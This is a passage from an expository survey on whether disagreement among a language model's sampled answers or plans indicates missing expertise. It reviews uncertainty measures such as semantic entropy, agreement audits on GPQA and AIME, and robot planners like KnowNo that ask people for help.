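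Models from different developers may also disagree because they interpret the same request differently. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) asked 16 models to write configuration files for services that automatically build and test software after every change. The 3,363 tasks came from the services' own documentation. Ghaleb examined by hand why the models diverged and found that the main reason was that some wrote only the fragment the task called for, while others wrote a whole workflow around it. All the models ran at temperature 0, so the disagreement was between models in an ensemble, not between samples from one model. It came mostly from different ideas of what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in one sentence.

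### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

Someone with only one model can ask it for a second prediction after showing it a first. If the first flip was heads, the model that knows its coin is fair still gives heads a probability of 0.5. The model that could not tell two heads from two tails now gives heads a probability of 1. The mutual information between the two answers measures this difference:

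$$I(Y_1;Y_2) = \sum_{y_1,y_2} p(y_1,y_2)\,\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

The mutual information is 0 for the fair coin and 0.69 nats for the other. In a less extreme case, a model proposes each bridge half the time but repeats whichever bridge is already in the prompt with probability 0.9. The mutual information is 0.37 nats, so about half the spread counts as epistemic.

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori and others (2024) apply this idea to existing language models. They put a model's earlier answers into the prompt, ask the question again, and measure how strongly the new answer depends on the old ones. The method assumes that right answers to the same question are independent, so seeing one should not change the probability of another. If a model's answers depend on each other, its distribution over answers must differ from the true one.

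*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tests the behaviour behind this method on an artificial task. Each question was a string of bits, and its answer was one more bit. If the string began with 0, the question had a fixed answer for the model to learn. If it began with 1, the researchers drew a new random answer every time the question appeared. After training, they put an answer in the prompt and asked the question. The model adopted that answer, right or wrong, on questions with a fixed answer, but its predictions did not change on questions with random answers.

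In that experiment, the first bit marked the kind of question. Ordinary requests have no such marker, so a model has to learn the difference from its training data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict two answers to the same question, letting it see the first when it predicts the second. In a test with statements about digits, seeing the first answer usually raised the probability of tokens that stated facts, but changed the probability of the opening, stylistic tokens little. Some samples showed the opposite pattern, and the method then produced impossible confidence scores above 1. Without these outliers, its confidence closely tracked the model's accuracy.

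This kind of training needs two separate answers to each question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that if a model is trained to predict pairs but sees only one answer per question, it can estimate total uncertainty but cannot separate its parts. Most pre-training text was not collected as pairs of independent answers, so an existing language model's reaction to an earlier answer is weaker evidence than that of a model trained on pairs.

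The reaction can also have other causes. A model may copy a plan because it has learned to go along with whatever a prompt contains, or change its plan because a repeated question usually means that the user disliked the first reply. Both make the answers dependent even when the model isn't missing any knowledge about the task. The artificial experiment also shows that copying doesn't indicate which answer is right. At best, asking again can help distinguish ignorance from harmless variety, but the user still has to find the correct plan elsewhere.

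### Several good plans

A system may be designed to produce varied plans. Drexler proposes organising AI systems as "open agencies" instead of single agents that both plan and act. People prompt generative models with goals, and the models return diverse plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help people select one, separate systems carry it out in small steps, and monitors guide revisions along the way. In routine operation, most of the plans are discarded. The proposal is meant for long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and Drexler accepts that a single agent may do well at narrow tasks like driving a car.

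In Drexler's open agency, a planner that returned ten copies of one factory design would be doing its job badly. A user who treated disagreement as a sign of an expertise gap would flag the planner whenever it worked as intended. The agency relies on critics to reject bad plans, and the spread of the plans does not measure how good the critics are. Drexler also allows one highly capable model to fill several roles, and a gap in the planner's expertise could then recur in the critic. His essay reports no experiments, so it shows that disagreement can be useful but not how often it is harmless.

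A planner with complete knowledge can have any amount of entropy. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, and picks each side half the time, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A task with five independent choices and two good options for each has 32 good plans, and a model that proposes them equally often has an entropy of 3.47 nats.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this weakens the signal. They began with factual questions that have several right answers and wrote three versions of each:

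- One version had a single right answer, because a detail ruled out the others.
- Another asked for any one of the right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- An ambiguous version left out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification.

GPT-5 drafted the versions, and human annotators checked and corrected them, producing 539 sets of three questions. The researchers tested 16 measures of uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged the answers and, for ambiguous questions, counted only a request for clarification as correct.

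They scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain answers first, up to 75 percent of them, and following the quality of the rest. The prediction–rejection ratio is 0 if a measure does no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly. Averaged over the five models, the ratios were:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous | All three versions |
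|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when questions had several right answers. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one right answer, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop. Their correct answers varied more, and the measures misclassified them as wrong more often. Semantic entropy's score fell by about a quarter but remained clearly better than chance.

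Tomov and colleagues report a more severe failure, in which the measures performed near chance. They built question sets and estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often the facts occur together in text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then tested how well each measure tracked a model's divergence from these distributions.

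That is a stricter target than a user of plans normally needs. A model that answers "Elsa" 99 percent of the time and "Anna" 1 percent is always right, but its divergence from the estimated distribution is 0.89 nats. Someone who wants one good plan loses nothing if the model always proposes the same one. Goloburda and colleagues' results are more relevant to such a user because any right answer counts as correct. They tested no reasoning models, and their questions had short factual answers. A planning task usually has many more acceptable answers than a factual question, so the loss could well be larger for plans.

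### Ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request can make a competent model's plans disagree. Suppose someone asks for a flight to San Jose, which could mean the city in California or the capital of Costa Rica. A model that knows both places might choose California in half of its sampled plans and Costa Rica in the other half.

Models often choose one reading of an ambiguous question and keep to it. Goloburda and colleagues found that their models almost never asked for clarification, and that ambiguous questions produced lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly. The uncertainty measures did worse on question sets that included ambiguous questions, partly because the models' answers agreed even when the user's meaning was unclear. If a model should ask for clarification and doesn't, that is a shortcoming, and the agreement among its answers hides it.

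*MAQA* (2024) also found that the AUROC of uncertainty measures fell much more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. Having several good answers therefore seems to cause more false alarms than ambiguity does, at least in question answering.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a signal of ambiguity, because uncertainty reflects both ambiguity and missing knowledge. The method must be trained on examples labeled for ambiguity, which may not exist for a given kind of plan. According to *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), earlier studies show that larger models and better prompts do not by themselves solve the problem of ambiguity.

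### Comparing outcomes and clarifying first

A defender of the signal can reply that these false alarms come from careless measurement. Users could first settle what the request means, then sample plans and count them as disagreeing only if their outcomes differ.

For the flight to San Jose, suppose the model considers two equally good departures to each city, so it proposes four plans, each with probability 0.25. The entropy is 1.39 nats. Half of it, 0.69 nats, is mutual information between the plan and the user's meaning. This half measures ambiguity, not missing knowledge of the world, and asking the user removes it. The other 0.69 nats comes from the choice between departures, and comparing plans by city and day of arrival removes it too. A perfectly competent model then shows no disagreement, as premise 2 requires.

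Software can check whether a request is ambiguous before asking the user to clarify it. One method is to have a model write and answer several clarified versions of the request, then check whether the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that the answers can mislead. A model that doesn't know how the British and American versions of a series ended may give the same guess for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent wordings differently, which makes a clear request look ambiguous. In both cases, the estimate of ambiguity partly reflects the model's ignorance.

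To test for this, they had different models answer the same clarified questions. On a set of ambiguous questions, smaller models detected ambiguity less well than larger ones from the same family, by as much as 4.2 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. Only the answering model varied, so the difference had to come from the model.

Their own method groups the clarifications by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, without using the answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on ordinary questions, questions about images, and requests for database queries, and compared the method with others that do use answers. Its average AUROC was 63.3, against 60.9 for the best method with answers. It did best, by about 5 points, on database queries, where several valid queries can have the same meaning. Plans are similar in that their wording can vary while the intention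 stays the same.

An AUROC of 63 is still a weak result, because 50 is chance. If software used this score to decide when to ask for clarification, it would often question users whose requests were clear and let unclear requests through. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the clarifications can miss a relevant interpretation or invent one. A model that has never learned of San José in Costa Rica will not ask which city the user means. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* adds that some transformations of a request can remove the ambiguity before anyone measures it. If a request for a flight to San Jose were rewritten as "a flight to San Jose, California", the sampled plans would agree, perhaps on the wrong city.

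Some disagreements also can't be resolved by any measure by itself, even when plans are compared by outcome. One flight may be cheap with a long stopover and another direct but expensive. These outcomes differ and both can be good, so the user has to state a preference before the disagreement can be interpreted. The two plans for the ulcer patient's blood thinner are a harder case, because they would still count as different when compared by outcome, and clarifying the request would not make them agree.

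Both steps make premise 2 more plausible because they remove two common causes of harmless disagreement. The remaining disagreement may come from missing knowledge, real trade-offs, a missed interpretation, or an unlikely token in a single run. To find out which, someone has to check the plans against a source outside the samples.

### Missing knowledge without spread

For questions with one right answer, Tomov and colleagues derive a guarantee for premise 3 from the training penalty. If the entropy is below about 0.2 nats, one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. The penalty is then at most 0.05 nats if that answer is right and at least 3.0 nats if it is wrong. Large penalties must be rare if the average is low. If the average penalty is 0.1 nats and 80 percent of answers have a probability this high, at least 95 percent of those answers are right.

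With an average penalty of 1 nat, the guarantee drops to 58 percent. The average penalty is likely to be high on the kinds of task where the model lacks expertise, so the guarantee is weakest on the tasks where a user most needs it.

A model can lack knowledge without its sampled plans disagreeing. If it has wrongly learned that a two-tailed coin has two heads, it answers "heads" every time. The entropy of its answers is 0, and showing it an earlier answer of "heads" leaves them unchanged. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues more generally that most current uncertainty methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct, and so miss errors that every sample repeats.

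## How well disagreement predicts wrong answers

To test whether disagreement predicts failure, researchers need many tasks on which they can tell failure from success. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, because a program can compare one letter with a key. Kopka and colleagues, by contrast, needed two physicians to settle the right advice for 45 medical cases. Most of the evidence therefore concerns wrong answers to single questions, which do not by themselves show that a model lacks expertise.

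### From voting to error detection

Researchers first used repeated sampling to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write several lines of reasoning for one question and kept the most common final answer. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time, the most common answer among many samples is almost always right.

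Agreement is harder to use as a confidence score than for voting, because a confidence score should be higher when the answer is right. Suppose the same model gives the same wrong answer to another question 90 percent of the time. The agreement share is then 0.9 on that question, which voting gets wrong, and only 0.4 on the earlier one, which voting gets right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that researchers invented self-consistency voting to raise accuracy, and that others later reused the agreement share to measure confidence.

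*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) was an early method for finding errors this way. It samples several more answers and measures how well they support the original answer. The idea is that facts recur across samples while fabrications vary. One version compares sequences of words, and another uses an entailment model to check for contradictions.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. In a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They restricted their claim to arbitrary errors, where irrelevant details such as the random seed change the answer. Semantic entropy isn't meant to detect a falsehood that a model learned from its training data and repeats in every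 sample.

### Hard questions with an answer key

Ding's own study is an audit of the agreement share as a confidence score. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 students ("runners" in the paper) sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1. Each student compared two models, or two prompts for GPT-4.1-mini, on the same questions, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The students collected 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

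The rank correlation between the agreement share and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. Agreement therefore carries some information about correctness, but not much.

This table shows how the GPQA results affect someone who trusts an answer when at least 80 percent of the samples agree. Each entry is one student's 50 samples for one question. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

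| Model | Wrong overall | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

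GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent agreement on 77 percent of the entries, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong, only slightly below the 52 percent error rate for all entries. When agreement was lower, about 65 percent of the answers were wrong. Disagreement is therefore some evidence of failure, but if a user discarded every answer that showed it, about a third of the discarded answers would be right, and the user would still miss 71 percent of the errors.

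GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's on the same questions, with a mean agreement share of 0.89 against 0.82, but they weren't more accurate. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This fits the earlier argument that rewarding correct answers favours agreement, although the audit does not test what caused the higher agreement.

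The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using one fixed prompt, 20 samples per question, and recorded model versions from April 2025. Mean agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1-mini, and both were right on 48 percent of the questions. So differences in prompts or versions don't seem to explain GPT-4.1's excess agreement. The rank correlation was also lower for GPT-4.1, at 0.35 against 0.41, but with only 48 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

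Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME (rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). The number of possible answers probably explains part of this difference. GPQA questions have four options, so even random guesses produce an agreement share of at least about a quarter, and a slight preference for one option can produce a clear majority. AIME answers can be any of a thousand integers, so samples that go wrong in different ways will rarely agree.

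Prompting GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step made its answers more accurate and cut the error rate at high agreement from 39 to 28 percent in the students' paired comparison. The improvement in rank correlation was borderline. Ding did not set out to test models trained to reason, though many current models are. Agreement still ranked answers well in another experiment that switched reasoning on and off.

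Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of the errors at high agreement may be correct answers scored as wrong.

### Agreement on a letter

Fifty samples can agree on option C because of its content or its position in the list. To separate these effects, Ding ran GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer, with the options in their original order and in two random orders.

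GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content across the different orders of the answer options for only 35 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4.1. For both models, the last position, D, was the most common answer only about 15 or 16 percent of the time, regardless of which option was there. An even spread would give 25 percent.

A user can't detect this by asking the same question fifty times with the list in the same order. Varying the order can reveal it, just as rewording a prompt can.

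GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent when the answer options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46 to 39 percent. A preference for certain letters doesn't obviously explain these drops, since the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters before shuffling. The models may have been trained on these published questions in their original order, or the drops may be partly due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence intervals before and after shuffling overlap.

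### When other models agree too

If one model's agreement with itself is weak evidence, another option is to consult a different developer's model. In an exploratory check, Ding gave the 48 GPQA questions to three Anthropic models, with ten samples per question. Ding could not control the temperature, and the models reason internally even when prompted for a direct answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

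| Model | Wrong among answers with at least 80% agreement | Rank correlation of agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions but answered only 58 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By these percentages, about six questions fell below 80 percent agreement, and Opus got about five of them wrong. Its answers were usually wrong when its plans disagreed, but about 15 of its 20 errors came with high agreement. Sonnet's result is the best in the audit and shows that agreement can sometimes be quite informative, although with 48 questions its confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.90.

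Ding then measured how often GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Two models that favor the same letters would sometimes agree anyway, so Ding compared this rate with that of a random reassignment of the wrong answers, which kept how often each model wrongly chose each letter.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
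|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. These shared errors also came with high agreement within each model. All four models got the same six of 46 questions wrong, including one where the key gives B and every model answered D. The key may be wrong for that question, or the models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. Either way, agreement between providers is not independent confirmation, and an ensemble of commercial models can miss the same gap in expertise as one of its members.

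### Saving samples and choosing models

Agreement worked better for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation with the stored samples, Ding stopped as soon as a consensus appeared, which took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early works as long as more samples wouldn't change the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Disagreement alone is not enough for choosing between models. It may identify a question that is hard for one model, but it gives no information about whether another model can answer it. A common scheme sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if the cheap model's samples disagree. In Ding's simulation, this scheme was at most 36 percent accurate, slightly better than the 34 percent from passing questions on at random but worse than the 40 percent from sending everything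 to GPT-4.1-mini. The scheme failed because it sent the hard questions to GPT-4.1, which was no better at them.

Other confidence signals did not clearly predict correctness better than agreement did. On 50 GPQA questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the confidence GPT-4.1-mini stated in words, and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its own answer being true, but the sample is too small to rank the three. Combining them reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone, so using several signals together may help.

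### Beyond multiple choice

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of wrong answers on 17 sets of tasks, including code and calls to software tools. Its main experiments used four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five samples per task. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a reference answer, and the comparison excluded cases where a model declined to answer.

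The table gives AUROC averages over the four models for five of the detectors, calculated from the published results. Three of the detectors use repeated samples. Perplexity uses only one answer and measures how improbable its tokens were under the model. SAPLMA is a classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and must first be trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Detector | Trivia | Common misconceptions | Maths word problems | Code | Tool calls | All 17 sets |
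|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy averaged 0.60 overall, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in several ways, including the number of samples, the model that checks entailment, and above all the tasks. On trivia, which is closest to the original experiments, semantic entropy reached 0.73.

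The misconception questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because many people answer them with a falsehood. All three sampling methods did much worse on these questions than on trivia, as one would expect if the models had learned some of the falsehoods and repeated them. The difference remained in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where semantic entropy scored 0.70 on trivia and 0.57 on the misconceptions.

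On the maths problems, however, semantic entropy was close to chance, while plain word overlap reached 0.71 on the same five samples. The samples therefore held a useful signal that semantic entropy missed. The answers to these problems contain long worked solutions, and the entailment model was probably unreliable at judging which of them meant the same thing.

Tool calls are the closest thing in this benchmark to the steps of a plan. On them, the sampling methods scored between 0.60 and 0.64, well below perplexity, which takes less compute because it needs no extra samples. More generally, Li and colleagues found that repeated sampling consistently took more compute and only sometimes improved results enough to justify it. SAPLMA scored an impressive 0.89, but it had labelled examples from the same set of tasks, which people looking for an unknown gap often lack.

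None of the AUROC scores in the main results is below 0.5, which is odd because a detector near chance should sometimes score below 0.5 on a small test set. The benchmark may have counted reversed rankings as correct, which would inflate the weakest scores.

### Languages with little training data

Disagreement matters most as a signal where a model knows little. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested this by asking four open-weight models the same factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For example, Llama 3.3 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answered wrongly in the other three languages. The model evidently has the fact but doesn't produce it in Hindi, which still counts as a lack of expertise on questions in Hindi.

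They took 20 samples per question at temperature 1 and judged a separate answer at temperature 0. For about 2,500 questions on capitals, the averages over the four models were:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are relatively robust, because accuracy fell by many more points than AUROC did. Their strongest evidence comes from classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Comparing points makes semantic entropy look more robust than it is. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59, which removes more than half of its advantage over chance. That is similar to the proportional fall in accuracy, which was about two thirds between English and Urdu.

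On questions about official languages, semantic entropy scored about as well in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu (0.66 to 0.69) as in English (0.68), although answer accuracy dropped by half or more. Marking errors may also explain some of the loss on capitals. The program counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check on capitals, it matched human judgement in 90 percent of cases in English but only 80 to 82 percent in the other languages, where most of its mistakes were rejecting right answers with a different spelling. SelfCheckGPT scores fell less than semantic entropy scores, but those for the Mistral models varied a lot with the number of samples, despite a statement in the text that they hardly changed.

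The models' distributions were more spread out in the weaker languages. For three of the models, the average entropy of the first token on the capital questions was 0.36 in English, 0.50 in German and 1.38 in Urdu. This supports the premise that missing knowledge produces spread, but the models' tokenizers also split Urdu text into more and rarer tokens, which alone can spread the probabilities. A general rise in disagreement also doesn't help identify which Urdu answers are wrong.

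Suppose samples disagree on 60 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6. At the Urdu accuracy of 26 percent, 81 percent of the answers with disagreement are wrong, but so are 65 percent of those with agreement, so it would be misleading to treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. At the English accuracy of 77 percent, the figures are 31 and 17 percent. Disagreement looks like an excellent sign of failure in Urdu mostly because failure is so common there.

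### From answers to plans

Some of this applies directly to plans. A prompt for a plan often lists hospitals, routes or tools, and a model may favour one because of its position, so shuffling the list is as useful a test for plans as for multiple-choice questions. The failure rate also has the same effect, because that effect is arithmetic. Stopping early can save samples too, if someone can tell when two plans count as the same.

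The advantage of a large answer space probably does not apply to plans, because a correct plan, unlike a correct AIME answer, can take many forms.

Voting can also fail on plans in a way that it can't on a single letter, because plans have parts. Suppose that of ten sampled plans for the soup in the metal pot, three heat the pot on the stove, three put it in the oven, and four use a ceramic bowl in the microwave. All ten are safe. But a program that takes the most common choice for each part would pick the metal pot, which six plans use, and the microwave, which four plans use. It would then put the metal pot in the microwave, which none of the plans proposed.

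Averaging agreement over the parts of a plan can also hide an important disagreement. If a plan involves 20 decisions and the samples are unanimous on 19 but evenly split between two options on the last, the average agreement share is 0.975. That looks like near certainty even if the split decision is the dose of a drug.

The most serious difference is that plans have no answer key. Ding could measure a 48 percent error rate at 80 percent agreement only because GPQA has one. The same threshold had a 28 percent error rate for a smaller model with a different prompt, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a new model, let alone for plans. Someone has to grade a set of plans of the relevant kind before the agreement share can be read as a level of confidence.

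## Disagreement between plans written in words

A written plan has no answer key, but someone can carry it out and see whether the task gets done. Researchers who build language-model planners for robots and software study uncertainty this way, usually so that the system will stop or ask for help at the right moment. Disagreement between plans may predict that a plan will fail, show that the instruction is ambiguous, or show that the planner lacks expertise, and these three findings are easy to confuse.

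Suppose someone asks a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and its planner sometimes picks a plastic bowl and sometimes a metal one. The planner may lack information about which bowl the user means, or it may never have learned that metal is dangerous in a microwave. Asking the user solves the first problem, but it solves the second only if the user knows about the danger.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

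Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use this request to introduce KnowNo, a procedure for planners that write a robot's next step in words. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene, the user's instruction and some worked examples, and writes four different candidate steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
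2. The software presents the list to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model gives to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers with a known error rate, supplies the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them, or stops the robot if none is right.

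KnowNo uses option probabilities and does not compare sampled plans. The two are related, because option letters sampled at temperature 1 would appear in roughly the proportions given by those probabilities. But the model writes its four candidates in a single reply, to a prompt that asks for different options. Even a planner that would choose the plastic bowl in all of a hundred samples has to list alternatives, and KnowNo then measures the probability it assigns to them.

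Scoring a letter also keeps long plans from getting low probabilities just because they are long. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help every time on instructions with a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79 percent of the time when they scored letters.

### A conformal threshold from nine scenarios

Suppose a designer collects nine scenarios, labels the right option in each, and finds that the model gave those options probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. Each scenario's nonconformity score is one minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The designer accepts a failure rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. With $N$ scores sorted from low to high, conformal prediction picks the one in position

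$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

The eighth score is 0.70, so the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

If a new scenario comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places among and around theirs. It therefore has at least an 80 percent chance of being no higher than the eighth score, in which case the right option stays in the set. Here are three possible results for the microwave request, assuming that the user wants the plastic bowl:

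| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | both bowls | asks |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | plastic bowl | acts correctly |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | metal bowl | acts dangerously |

In the last row, the model is confidently wrong, and nobody gets a chance to correct it. The guarantee allows this in up to 20 percent of scenarios on average.

### What the guarantee covers

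The guarantee is that the robot and its human helper together complete at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the tasks. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and made the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99 percent of the calibration sets they could have drawn.

The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, because human help counts towards success. In the kitchen experiments, the target success rate was 85 percent, and planners based on PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 both reached 87 percent. The PaLM-2L robot asked for help on 67 percent of tasks and the GPT-3.5 robot on 86 percent. Meeting the target is no evidence that a planner has expertise, because a model that gave every option a probability of 0.2 would also meet it by asking for help every time.

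The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. If a tenth of the tasks involve a microwave, the robot can fail every one of them and still complete 80 percent overall. Those failures would be an expertise gap in the sense used here, because they concentrate in one kind of task, but the overall success rate would not reveal it.

Several assumptions must also hold. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the person must choose correctly when asked, the text must describe the scene accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. The last assumption matters in practice, since in the kitchen the PaLM-2L planner got 87 percent of the plans right but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

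For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 41 percent without help to 76 percent, but the robot asked for help in 92 percent of the trials. Most of these requests presumably reflect missing facts about the user. For example, the prompt did not include whether this person likes cheese, and the planner could not infer it from general expertise.

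KnowNo can also ask for help when every option in its set is acceptable. If someone says "bring me a cola" and either Coke or Pepsi would do, the set may contain both, and the robot asks the person to pick one.

### Twenty votes instead of one probability

One method that Ren and colleagues compared with KnowNo comes close to measuring disagreement between samples. They asked the model the same multiple-choice question 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, and used each option's share of the votes as its probability. They call this an ensemble, although all the votes come from one model. The method adds options to the set, starting with the most popular, until their combined share reaches $1-\varepsilon$.

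The voting method did well when the designer tolerated a fairly high failure rate, achieving a high success rate with little human help. At stricter settings it stopped improving. In some scenarios the right option received none of the 20 votes, so the robot never offered that option, however often it asked for help. The method also took 20 times as much computation, and it did not reliably hit the success rate the user had set, because vote shares aren't calibrated.

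The scenarios where the right option gets no votes matter for the claim about expertise, because votes can only show disagreement among options the model picks. Conformal calibration could correct the scale of the vote shares, but it could not distinguish a right option with no votes from a wrong one with no votes, so keeping the right one would mean keeping every other option with no votes. Ren and colleagues suggest combining votes with conformal prediction in future work, but they did not test it.

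### Ruling out impossible actions

Some of a planner's hesitation is over actions that the robot couldn't perform at all. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, keep KnowNo's multiple-choice question but multiply each option's probability by a feasibility score $a$:

$$p(y) = p^*(y) \cdot a(y)$$

An earlier version, *Towards Robots That Know When They Need Help* (2024), calls this an affordance score, after the robotics term for what an environment allows a robot to do. It tests three ways to obtain the score. The simplest gives 1 if every object the option names is in the scene and 0 otherwise. The second averages an image-recognition model's confidence that the named objects are present. The third asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" in the scene and uses the probability of the answer "True".

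Suppose the safety question gives the plastic bowl 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05, and the threshold stays at 0.30. In the first row of the table above, the plastic bowl then scores 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.02, so the robot acts without asking. In the last row, both bowls fall below 0.10 and no option remains. Mullen and Manocha have the robot ask in that case too, so with the check it would ask instead of confidently making a dangerous mistake.

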